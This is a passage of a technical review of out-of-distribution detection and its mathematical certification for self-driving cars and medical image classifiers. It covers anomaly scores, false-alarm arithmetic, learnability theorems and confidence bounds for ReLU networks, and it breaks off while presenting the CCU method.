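# Certified detection of anomalous inputs in autonomous driving and automated diagnosis

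## Open-world deployment, anomalous inputs and what a certificate states

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the area of machine learning concerned with recognising inputs unlike the data used to build a model. A model learns from a finite collection of examples, and its developers usually measure its accuracy on other examples from the same collection. After release, it also receives inputs from elsewhere. A detector scores how unusual each input is and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. The system can then use a fallback instead of acting on the model's output, such as slowing the car, asking a remote operator or sending the scan to a radiologist. In this field, a certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a detector, with its assumptions written out. It differs from a regulator's approval, although a manufacturer might offer a certificate when seeking that approval.

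Two cases illustrate most of the difficulties. In the first, an automated car's camera films an object that was absent from the training data, such as a mattress lying across the lane. The software has categories such as cars, cyclists and signs but none for mattresses, so it may classify the mattress as one of these, or as road surface, with high confidence.

The second case is a program that reads chest X-rays or photographs of the retina. Its input may be anomalous because the patient has a disease that the training set lacked, the hospital has bought a new scanner, or someone has filed a knee X-ray as a chest X-ray. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, explain that a standard network trained on nine retinal conditions assigns one of those nine to every image, even one that shows a tenth disease or no eye at all.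 Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, ran a widely used chest X-ray classifier on X-rays of other body parts. Without a separate detector, its outputs distinguished chest X-rays from other images no better than chance. They worry that where software sorts the reading queue, a knee X-ray confidently labelled with lung disease will be read first while a patient with a collapsed lung waits.

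### Why the operator controls so few of the inputs

Most developers assume that the inputs a system receives in use come independently from the same distribution as its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls this the closed-world assumption. This assumption fails on the road for ordinary reasons. The maker of an automated vehicle can restrict it to stated roads, weather and speeds, known as its operational design domain (ODD), but cannot control what other people drop, wear, build or drive within that domain. A medical device's intended use sets the same kind of limits.

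*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a University of York review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), lists many other ways that unfamiliar inputs arise. Rain or fog may be heavier than the designers planned for, an owner may import a car built for American roads into Britain, or a bridge closure may send the car through a tunnel. Developers collect more examples in advance, but some of the situations that matter most are too dangerous to stage or too rare to turn up during recording.

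Hospital staff decide which images go to which program, but in practice the sorting depends on labels that they enter at least partly by hand. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025) reports that two radiologists reviewed the body-part labels at two hospitals. They changed 3.9% of the labels on about 298,000 radiographs at one hospital and 12.8% on about 91,000, or more than 11,000 images, at the other. Only some of those errors would have sent an image to the wrong program, and some may be confusions between neighbouring regions. The same researchers trained a network that recognises the body part almost without error, so software can largely catch this kind of mistake. A disease absent from the program's training data is harder to catch, because the program's purpose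 is to find disease and no label identifies it beforehand.

### How testing on one source hides the risk

None of this shows up when the test images come from the same source as the training images. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a network to grade the damage that diabetes does to the retina. It found 92.7% of the cases that needed referral in held-out images from the same public collection, but only 35.0% in 1,744 images from a second collection. Specificity, the share of eyes not needing referral that the network correctly did not refer, rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, so a clinic monitoring for a surge of unnecessary referrals would not have noticed the problem. Resetting the decision thresholds with labels from the second collection recovered only part of the loss. The two collections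 may follow somewhat different grading rules, which could account for some of the gap. The network was also a small academic model.

Most reported drops are milder. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that all six models it covers did worse on independent data, usually by a little. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* reports that one commercial product's accuracy differed between hospitals, for reasons the retrospective study could not determine.

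Only 18.8% of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* tested their models on outside data. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies ask hospitals to at least compare their own scanners, protocols and patients with those in the manufacturer's tests. This is sensible at the time of purchase, but it does not help identify a single odd image that arrives two years later, which is what the detector is for.

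### Kinds of anomaly

Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways, which call for different responses. In one, called covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different, for example because it is night or because another company made the scanner. The distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the correct label $y$ given the input $x$, does not. A model may or may not remain accurate under such a shift.

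A new class, or semantic shift, is worse because the correct answer is not among the model's possible outputs. The mattress and the tenth retinal disease are both new classes.

Sensor faults include a camera that produces blurred images, a loose mounting that vibrates, and a module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. Hodge and colleagues count these among the causes of covariate shift, which is statistically reasonable. But a fault tends to affect every input until somebody repairs it, so a fallback that only slows the vehicle for one odd frame does not deal with a broken camera.

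Yang and colleagues also classify deliberate manipulation as covariate shift. The standard case is the adversarial example, an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model err. The term "covariate shift" obscures the fact that an attacker searches for inputs that defeat the detector rather than sampling from a fixed distribution, so the detector's past error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform against that attacker.

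Anomalies can also be divided into near and far. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers into one detector, defines near anomalies as inputs that differ from normal ones only in their class, and far anomalies as inputs that also look markedly different. *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, a study of a program that reads cross-sectional scans of the retina, used scans of three other retinal diseases as near anomalies and ordinary photographs of the retina as far ones.

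Far anomalies are much easier to detect than near ones. Wang and colleagues' detector flagged between 96% and 99.8% of images that were not retinal photographs, but only 82% and 87% of retinal photographs in two sets showing diseases outside the nine it covered. An earlier study by Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sorted anomalous medical images into unrelated images, badly prepared images and images showing an unseen disease. On chest X-rays, many detectors handled the first two kinds adequately, but none did significantly better than chance on unseen diseases.

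Part of the explanation is that many detectors respond mainly to appearance. In an experiment in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), three detectors rated one familiar image as more normal than 99% of a set of images from new classes. The researchers then modestly changed the image's appearance. The object and the classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the detectors now rated the image as more normal than only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% of the new-class images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives a similar explanation and reports that a simple model of low-level image statistics can detect changes of appearance almost perfectly. A detector of this sort might flag a familiar street at dusk but miss a strange object in good light. In a clinic, it might flag every image from a new scanner but miss a rare disease in an image from the old one.

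Researchers also disagree about whether a change of appearance should count as an anomaly. In most of the literature, including *COOkeD*, it does not, because a good classifier should be able to handle it. Yang and colleagues accept an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model may have to reject anything that differs from its training data. Results on "OOD inputs" in two papers can therefore refer to different kinds of input. The wider definition is better for safety purposes. Under it, an input is anomalous, or OOD, if it comes from a different source than the data used to build and calibrate the model, whether the difference lies in the object, the disease or the sensor. Inputs from the same source are normal, or in-distribution.

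### Inside the permitted domain and still unfamiliar

A vehicle can meet unfamiliar inputs even while it stays within its operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues show why with a map of regions. The largest region, W, holds everything the system could encounter. W contains C, the ODD, for which the maker has to argue that the system is safe. The region the model has learned, M, covers C only approximately and has gaps, which they label B. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market; the X-ray column below applies the same scheme to a chest classifier.

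| Region | Traffic-sign detector | Chest X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Outside C | A Chinese sign | A knee |
| Inside C, outside M | A rare sign with very few training images | A chest with a disease that the training set lacked |
| B, a gap within M | A sign that the model failed to learn because of how its developers tuned the training | A disease with plenty of training images that the network still confuses with another |

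The cause and the remedy differ from row to row. A check on the ODD, such as a map position, a rain sensor or a body-part label, can catch some of the inputs in the top row, but not the rare sign or the unseen disease, because those inputs meet every stated condition. Only a detector that compares the input with what the model has learned might catch them. For a vehicle meant to drive anywhere in any conditions, C and W coincide, so the top row disappears and every unfamiliar input is permitted.

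Gaps of type B pose another problem because the inputs can be close to the training data, and a score that measures distance from that data may then rate them as ordinary. The model errs and the detector, though working as designed, does not flag the input. A detector can also flag harmless inputs, since unfamiliarity is only loosely related to danger. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot whose training images all came from buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings are anomalous for this robot but have no bearing on whether it will hit anything.

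### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector consists of an anomaly score $s(x)$ and a threshold $t$, and it flags an input $x$ when $s(x) > t$. A false alarm is a normal input that the detector flags, and a miss is an anomalous input that it does not flag. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses.

Four scores come up again and again. Softmax confidence is the highest of the class probabilities that a classifier outputs, and a low value suggests an anomaly. Energy combines all the classifier's raw outputs, the logits $f^c(x)$ for classes $c = 1, \dots, C$, into one number, which *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives as

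$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f^c(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant, often 1, and a high value suggests an anomaly. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's internal features in the network lie from the average for the nearest class, in units of the spread of the data. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from those features to the closest training examples.

Energy can distinguish two images that receive the same softmax confidence. Suppose a three-class network outputs logits of 9, 1 and 1 for one image and 5, −3 and −3 for another. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get a confidence of 99.9%. Their energies at $T = 1$ are about −9 and −5, and the higher energy of the second image suggests that it is more anomalous. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed using energy to detect anomalous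 inputs because softmax confidence is often high on them. Other scores can work better, however. When Wollek and colleagues tried to separate chest X-rays from X-rays of other body parts, an energy score reached an average AUROC of 0.724 and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.982.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomalous input gets a more anomalous score than a random normal one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.95. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector misses about a quarter of the anomalies. If only 0.1% of normal inputs may trigger false alarms,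 it misses more than three quarters. Hodge and colleagues argue that a low miss rate matters more than a high AUROC in safety-critical use, though they add that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

The meaning of "positive" varies in this literature. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as positives, so a false positive is a missed anomaly, whereas Hodge and colleagues use the term for a false alarm. Under the first convention, a common benchmark figure, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, is the share of anomalies missed when 5% of normal inputs raise false alarms.

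### What rarity does to a good detector

Error rates of a few per cent sound respectable until one asks how many anomalies there are. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are anomalous, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)\,a}.$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. In a million inputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 anomalous ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 normal ones, so only 1.9% of its 50,900 flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%.

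The practical effect of these rates depends on the setting. A camera system that scores ten frames a second would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. They would probably come in runs, since successive frames resemble each other, but a car still could not brake for all of them. A department that processes 200 X-rays a day would get ten false alarms a day and about one true anomaly every five days. A radiologist would have to look at the image behind each false alarm, though somebody might have read it anyway. Prevalence matters just as much as the setting. If 5% of the images were anomalous, which is conceivable where labelling is poor, half of the same detector's flags would be real.

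The false-alarm rate may also change from one dataset to another. Wang and colleagues fixed a threshold and applied it to three sets of photographs showing the nine conditions in the training data. The detector flagged 9.75% of images in the internal test set, 23.22% in a set from another source, and 47.55% in a set with early or ambiguous signs of disease. Many of these flags were useful, because the classifier was much more accurate on the remaining images. But a clinic that had planned its staffing around the first figure would have had far too few ophthalmologists.

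### What a certificate has to contain

Engineers who want to rely on a detector have to defend it in a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues ask for measurable requirements, such as a given false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of phrases like "a robust OOD detector". They also note that neural networks generally lack the theoretical guarantees that safety certification needs. A certificate is an attempt to supply such a guarantee, and its author has to specify four things.

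A certificate may bound the false-alarm rate, the miss rate, or the score of a single input. A bound on the false-alarm rate alone is of little use, because a detector that never flags anything meets it.

A certificate must also specify which inputs its bound covers, for example "normal chest X-rays from the two scanners in this department". "All anomalies" is too broad, because impossibility results show that no detector trained only on normal data can work against every conceivable anomaly.

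Many guarantees also depend on assumptions about a calibration set, the normal examples that developers hold out from training and use to set the threshold. These guarantees typically assume that the calibration examples and new normal inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. An increase like the one from 9.75% to 23.22% in the retinal study can occur when images come from another source and this assumption fails.

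The last item is the confidence level, the probability that the bound holds. An unlucky calibration set can make the threshold too low or too high, so a certificate that relies on a calibration set should state how often that may happen.

Existing certificates are mainly of two kinds. A worst-case certificate covers one input and every altered version of it within a stated perturbation radius, the largest change that the proof allows. For one photograph of the mattress, it might establish that changing any or all pixels by up to two brightness levels each cannot bring the anomaly score below the threshold. Proofs of this type, produced by methods such as interval bounds, need no assumption about where inputs come from, hold against deliberate manipulation within the radius, and usually hold with certainty. A photograph of the same mattress from another angle lies far outside the radius and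 needs its own proof.

A statistical certificate bounds a rate over many inputs. For the chest classifier, it might establish with 95% confidence that the detector will flag at most 5% of normal X-rays from the department's current scanners. A common tool is the conformal p-value, which ranks a new input's score among the calibration scores. The guarantee does not apply to any particular patient, and it lapses when the hospital replaces a scanner, because the calibration images no longer represent the new X-rays.

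## What theory says can be learned from normal data alone

Neither kind of certificate bounds how often a detector will miss kinds of anomalies that nobody has collected. Whether any proof could do so is a question for learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which rules an algorithm can infer from examples and how many examples it needs. Here the detector must learn to tell normal inputs from anomalous ones using only normal examples. The impossibility results mentioned earlier apply without further assumptions, but some algorithms succeed if one assumes enough about where the anomalies lie.

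### The learning problem

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider an algorithm that receives a sample of normal inputs and outputs a detector. The detector then faces a mixture in which a share $\pi$ of the inputs comes from an anomalous distribution that played no part in training. If its false-alarm rate is $a$ and its miss rate is $m$, its risk is

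$$R = (1-\pi)\,a + \pi\, m.$$

They also count normal inputs that the system puts in the wrong class, but the argument does not need this.

Detection is learnable, in their sense, if a single algorithm's risk approaches the lowest that any detector in its class could achieve as the sample grows. The same rate of convergence must hold for every permitted pair of normal and anomalous distributions, so learnability depends on which pairs are permitted. The algorithm must also work for every proportion $\pi$ of anomalous inputs, since a sample of normal chest X-rays contains no information about what share of later images will be knee X-rays.

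This last demand produces a necessary condition, which they call the linear condition. For every $\pi$ and every permitted pair,

$$\inf_h \big[(1-\pi)\,a(h) + \pi\, m(h)\big] = (1-\pi)\inf_h a(h) + \pi \inf_h m(h),$$

where $h$ runs over the available detectors. In other words, a single detector must be able to come as close as one likes to the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate at once.

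The condition fails when normal and anomalous inputs overlap. Suppose a fifth of healthy X-rays are indistinguishable from a fifth of X-rays showing some unseen disease. A detector that accepts these images has a risk of at least $0.2\pi$, and one that flags them has a risk of at least $0.2(1-\pi)$, so the left-hand side is the smaller of these two values. The right-hand side is zero, because flagging nothing gives no false alarms and flagging everything gives no misses. Fang and colleagues conclude that if every pair of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two different detectors.

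This result is less serious than it sounds, because no method could separate identical images, and a clinic that knows the disease is rare can sensibly accept them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that overlap need not prevent learning when $\pi$ is known.

Fang and colleagues' next theorem is more troubling because it applies even when normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap. It concerns classes of detectors with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. This is enough for ordinary supervised learning to succeed, but it is not enough for anomaly detection under two conditions. The first is that for any given input, at least one detector in the class flags it, and the second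 is that the class has no cap on how many inputs a detector may accept. A similar theorem holds for AUROC, so a better choice of threshold would not help.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection remains impossible even without restricting the class of detectors. They compare scenarios that produce the same training data but need different detectors.

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, normal inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all anomalies are at 2. In the second, normal inputs are spread the same way except for a gap one millionth wide, and every anomaly is at a single point inside that gap. A training sample of 1,000 inputs from the first world has a 99.9% chance of containing nothing from the gap, in which case it could equally have come from the second. If the detector accepts the point in the gap, it misses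 every anomaly in the second world. Flagging that one point would cause almost no false alarms in the first world, but the gap could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A detector that catches the anomalies wherever the gap is must flag nearly everything between 0 and 1, including nearly every normal input in the first world.

The same reasoning gives a number. Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected risk at or below $\lambda$ in all these worlds. It can then accept any given point with a probability of at most about $\lambda/\pi$, or it would miss too many anomalies in the world where they fall on that point. In the first world, it therefore flags at least a share $1-\lambda/\pi$ of normal inputs on average, so that

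$$\lambda \ge (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\pi}\right), \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad \lambda \ge \pi(1-\pi).$$

A detector that never flags anything has a risk of exactly $\pi$, the fraction of inputs that are anomalous. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, this detector has a risk of 0.001, and no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 0.000999.

The medical counterpart is a faint shadow that appears in none of the training X-rays. It could be a harmless anatomical variant that the sample happened to lack, or it could be a disease. A radiologist may know which, but from sources other than the training images.

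### How many examples, and who decides

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if the developer can name in advance a sample size that suffices for every permitted pair of distributions. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always stops eventually and meets its target with the stated confidence, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distributions. If detection is only non-uniformly learnable, a manufacturer would have to keep collecting images until the algorithm stops, without knowing when that will be.

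A no-free-lunch theorem limits the first kind. If $2N$ of $3N$ possible inputs are normal and $N$ are anomalous, and any such division is possible, then a training sample of $N$ inputs leaves at least $N$ normal ones unseen. Nothing in the sample distinguishes these from the $N$ anomalies. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can then guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of $\pi$ and $(1-\pi)/2$. When fewer than a third of inputs are anomalous, that bound is $\pi$, the same risk as a detector that never flags. If the permitted distributions allow such divisions for every $N$, no fixed sample size is enough to guarantee a risk below the bound.

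One of Fang and colleagues' positive results is that detection without overlap is learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images. The theorem also shows that this result is of little practical help. There are about $10^{236}$ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the counting argument applies until the sample contains about a third that many.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

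Garov and Chaudhuri work out what happens when one assumes more than a lack of overlap:

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample can keep growing | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Normal and anomalous inputs lie more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs lie in a region of known size |
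| No overlap, and normal inputs occupy a convex region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and the normal distribution has a density | Yes | No |

If the region of normal inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, a learner can safely accept everything between its training examples. But if nearly all normal inputs lie on the rim of a disc, the learner still rejects every rim input outside its training sample, because the shape spanned by a finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points.

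Smoothness here means Hölder continuity, $|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$ for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$, where $f$ is a probability density. If the anomalies' density is smooth and zero wherever normal inputs occur, it can only rise gradually away from them. A small ball around a training example then contains few anomalies, and the learner can accept inputs inside it at little risk. If the normal density is smooth, it must fall gradually to zero before it reaches any anomaly, and the learner can flag regions where training examples are sparse. Both assumptions allow anomalies close to normal inputs, which the assumption of a distance $\tau$ between them excludes. But the first assumption is about data that nobody has, and the second requires estimating a density, which takes a great many examples in high dimensions.

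Fang and colleagues prove a related positive result for cases where the equal mixture of the normal and anomalous distributions has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere. The argument from two worlds fails under this bound, because a gap one millionth wide can hold at most $2b$ millionths of the anomalies. The result also requires a class of detectors that has limited complexity and contains one that makes no errors.

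### A detector that never accepts an anomaly

Most of the positive results come from one procedure. Given a training sample, the learner considers every permitted pair of distributions that could have produced it, and accepts an input only if it is not anomalous under any of them. The miss rate is zero whatever the sample size, so more examples only reduce false alarms.

If every anomaly is more than $\tau$ from every normal input, the learner can use a simple version of this procedure that accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example and flags it otherwise. It flags every anomaly because all the training examples are normal. This is the nearest-neighbour detector, with a threshold set by the assumed separation $\tau$ instead of a calibration set.

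The difficulty is the number of examples needed. If distance is measured in the max norm (the largest difference in any one coordinate) and $\tau = 0.1$, each training example covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five of these fit along each side of a unit cube, so covering the unit cube takes $5^2 = 25$ well-placed examples in two dimensions and $5^{10}$, about 9.8 million, in ten. Tolerating some false alarms hardly reduces this number. If normal inputs are spread evenly over the ten-dimensional cube, a 5% false-alarm rate still requires at least 9.3 million examples.

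Real examples arrive at random, so they leave parts of the normal region uncovered. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the region into $M$ cells, each small enough that one example covers all of it, and shows that roughly $(M/\epsilon)\log(M/\delta)$ examples suffice for a false-alarm rate of at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. In the max norm with $\tau = 0.1$, there are 100 cells in two dimensions and $10^{10}$ in ten. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 15,000 examples in two dimensions and five trillion in ten. These are worst-case figures, and easier distributions need fewer examples. But a small colour photograph has over 100,000 dimensions, so the method is impractical on raw pixels unless normal images occupy a very thin part of that space.

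The developer must also supply $\tau$, because it cannot be learned from normal data. If $\tau$ is too large, the proof is invalid, and the error cannot be detected from the training data. Choosing a smaller $\tau$ reduces this risk but sharply increases the covering number. In ten dimensions, halving $\tau$ to 0.05 multiplies the covering number by 1,024, to ten billion.

Which anomalies a detector can flag also depends on how it measures distance between inputs. Suppose a mattress covers 1% of a camera frame and changes the brightness of those pixels by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while dusk lowers every pixel by 0.1. In root-mean-square distance, the mattress moves the frame by 0.05 and dusk moves it by 0.1, so a detector that tolerates dusk also accepts the mattress. In the max norm, the mattress moves it by 0.5 and dusk by 0.1, so a detector can tolerate dusk and flag the mattress. Neither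 distance suits every anomaly, and the max norm also reacts to a single dead pixel.

### What a classifier's features leave out

Engineers usually measure distance in a trained classifier's internal features, which have far fewer dimensions than raw pixels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this changes the problem. A large distance in feature space shows that the classifier represents an input unusually, and low confidence shows that it cannot choose between its labels. Neither shows whether the input came from another distribution, and training on normal classes does not require the network to keep the information needed to determine that.

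Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. When they tested it on photographs of dogs, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in the training task required it to tell the two apart. Confidence fails in a similar way. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Conversely, a classifier can have low confidence on a normal photograph that shows several objects.

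To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues used three sets of anomalies and four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of labeled normal and anomalous images, then tested it on other images of both kinds. An ordinary detector has no access to these labels, so the oracle's score serves as an estimate of the best any detector could do with those features. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate normal images from anomalous ones.

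In a second experiment, they gave Mahalanobis distance a smaller advantage, using the anomalies only to choose how many principal components (the main directions of variation across normal and anomalous features together) it should include. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, the more recent type of network in the test, it closed nearly all of the reducible gap. The useful directions were present in the features, but a detector fitted to normal data did not favour them. Directions chosen for one set of anomalies also made detection worse on the others. This is a risk in practice because, as Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, developers often tune detectors on a conveniently chosen set of anomalies, which may not resemble the ones that occur in use.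 Training on sample anomalies carries the same risk.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is too strong. Their oracle draws a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more. A different network would also have different features. They found that the error fell slowly with scale. It was still above 5% on new ImageNet classes for the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data.

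Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with other data. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a linear classifier that used labelled anomalies reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to normal data alone matched it. But he traced one failure, a detector that scored 0.326 on memos, to a faulty test. The benchmark counted memos as anomalous, although the detector's normal training examples included them. After he removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911. Some published failures may therefore be benchmark errors, and anyone who repeats the oracle experiment should first check that the anomalies are absent from the training set.

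### Why a better model of normal data is not enough

An alternative is to drop the classifier, estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of normal inputs, and flag inputs where it is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this approach can fail even when the estimate is exact, because density depends on the units used to record the data. Early failures had seemed to result from poor density estimates.

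Suppose a sensor reading $x$ between 0 and 1 has the density $p(x) = 2x$. A reading of 0.2 has a density of 0.4 and a reading of 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so the first looks more anomalous. Now record the same readings as $z = x^4$. Stretching an axis lowers the density and squeezing it raises the density, by the factor that the change-of-variables formula gives:

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p(x)}{|dz/dx|} = \frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}.$$

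The first reading now has a density of 12.5 and the second about 0.6, so their order has reversed. If we had recorded $z = x^2$ instead, the density would be 1 everywhere and the method could not rank the readings. Neither change of scale loses any information. The choice of scale matters in practice because cameras routinely apply power curves to brightness before they save an image. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can rank the points in any order, and conclude that density methods rely on an unstated assumption that the chosen coordinates are the right ones.

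Li and colleagues point out that, by Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is anomalous depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{anomalous})/p(x)$. This ratio does not change with the coordinates, but its numerator describes the anomalies, and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of normal inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A false model that puts the centre of the normal inputs far to the left gives about 0.92, because it ranks every input by how far to the right it lies, and the anomalies lie to the right. They also found that a model of ImageNet features got steadily better at detecting new classes as they made it fit the normal data less well.

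Frequency can mislead in the same way. If normal data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat, with dogs and cats equally common, an accurate model gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. It would rate every dog as more anomalous than every cat, which doesn't help detect inputs that are neither, such as airplanes.

Other single scores can fail too. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, for almost any score computed from an input, there are other distributions whose inputs have exactly the same spread of scores as normal inputs. For inputs from these distributions, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The proof shows only that such distributions exist, and they may be contrived ones that never arise on roads or in hospitals.

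### Whether real data have the structure the theorems need

The main reply to the pessimistic results comes from Garov and Chaudhuri, who suggest that detectors work in practice because real data are well behaved and nobody picks the anomalies to defeat the detector. A mattress that falls off a lorry, for example, was not chosen to exploit a gap in the training data. They admit that their positive theorems do not yet explain the practical success, and propose studying average cases instead of worst ones. This would help with accidental anomalies but not with deliberate attacks. Fang and colleagues likewise regard anomalies far from the normal data as learnable, and leave those near it as an open question.

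The evidence fits that division. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies networks whose training images all come from one domain and so share a visual style. Its method uses a teacher network to guide training, and the paper also tests a detector built directly on that teacher. With 5% false alarms, this detector missed 1.09% of anomalies from other domains on average over eight benchmarks. It missed 81.21% when the anomalies were withheld classes from the same domain. The teacher's features seem to separate anomalies from normal images usefully in the first case but not in the second, which includes an unseen disease on an ordinary chest X-ray.

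A developer can test the assumption for a particular product. The developer first fixes a network, a distance and a value of $\tau$ large enough to accept 95% of fresh normal inputs, then counts how many anomalies withheld from training, such as whole diseases, scanners or types of object, lie within $\tau$ of a training example. If none of 300 do, the miss rate for anomalies from that source is below 1% with 95% confidence. Choosing $\tau$ after seeing the anomalies would invalidate the test.

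If many anomalies lie within $\tau$, Li and colleagues' oracle, a classifier trained on labelled anomalies, can help find the cause. If the classifier also fails, the features probably lack the information needed to detect the anomalies, and the developer needs a different network. If it succeeds, the distance weights the wrong features.

Another test requires no anomalies. The developer can train on growing portions of the normal data and measure how quickly the distance shrinks between a new normal input and its nearest training example. If halving that distance takes four times as many examples, the data behave as if they had two dimensions, and the covering procedure may be practical. If it takes about 1,000 times as many, they behave as if they had ten.

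Good results on withheld diseases do not prove that the next unseen disease will lie beyond $\tau$. The developer has to argue for this from medical knowledge, for instance by showing that the withheld diseases include the ones that most resemble healthy tissue.

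## Proofs that bound a classifier's confidence around one input

The impossibility theorems concern anomalies that nobody has collected, so they do not rule out a worst-case certificate for an anomaly the developer already has. Most published proofs of this kind are for detectors that use softmax confidence, so they must show that confidence stays below some value throughout a small region around the anomaly. Ordinary networks do not guarantee this, because they can be almost certain of their answer far from all training data, and also right next to an anomaly they would otherwise recognise.

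### Why confidence grows far from the data

Most image classifiers are ReLU networks. They alternate layers that compute weighted sums with the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and its outputs are linear inside each region.

As any input $x$ other than zero is multiplied by a larger and larger number $\beta$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. Within that region every logit changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing logit's lead over the others keeps increasing. If one logit grows as $2\beta$ and the only other one as $\beta$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$, which is 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99995 at $\beta = 10$. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know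 When They Don't Know*, cite an earlier proof that this happens in almost all ReLU networks, so only a change of architecture can prevent it.

Their own change, called CCU, adds two density models, each a mixture of bell curves. One describes the normal data and the other describes a large collection of sample anomalies. With equal weight on the two, the probability of class $y$ out of $K$ becomes

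$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,p(x \mid \text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\,p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})}.$$

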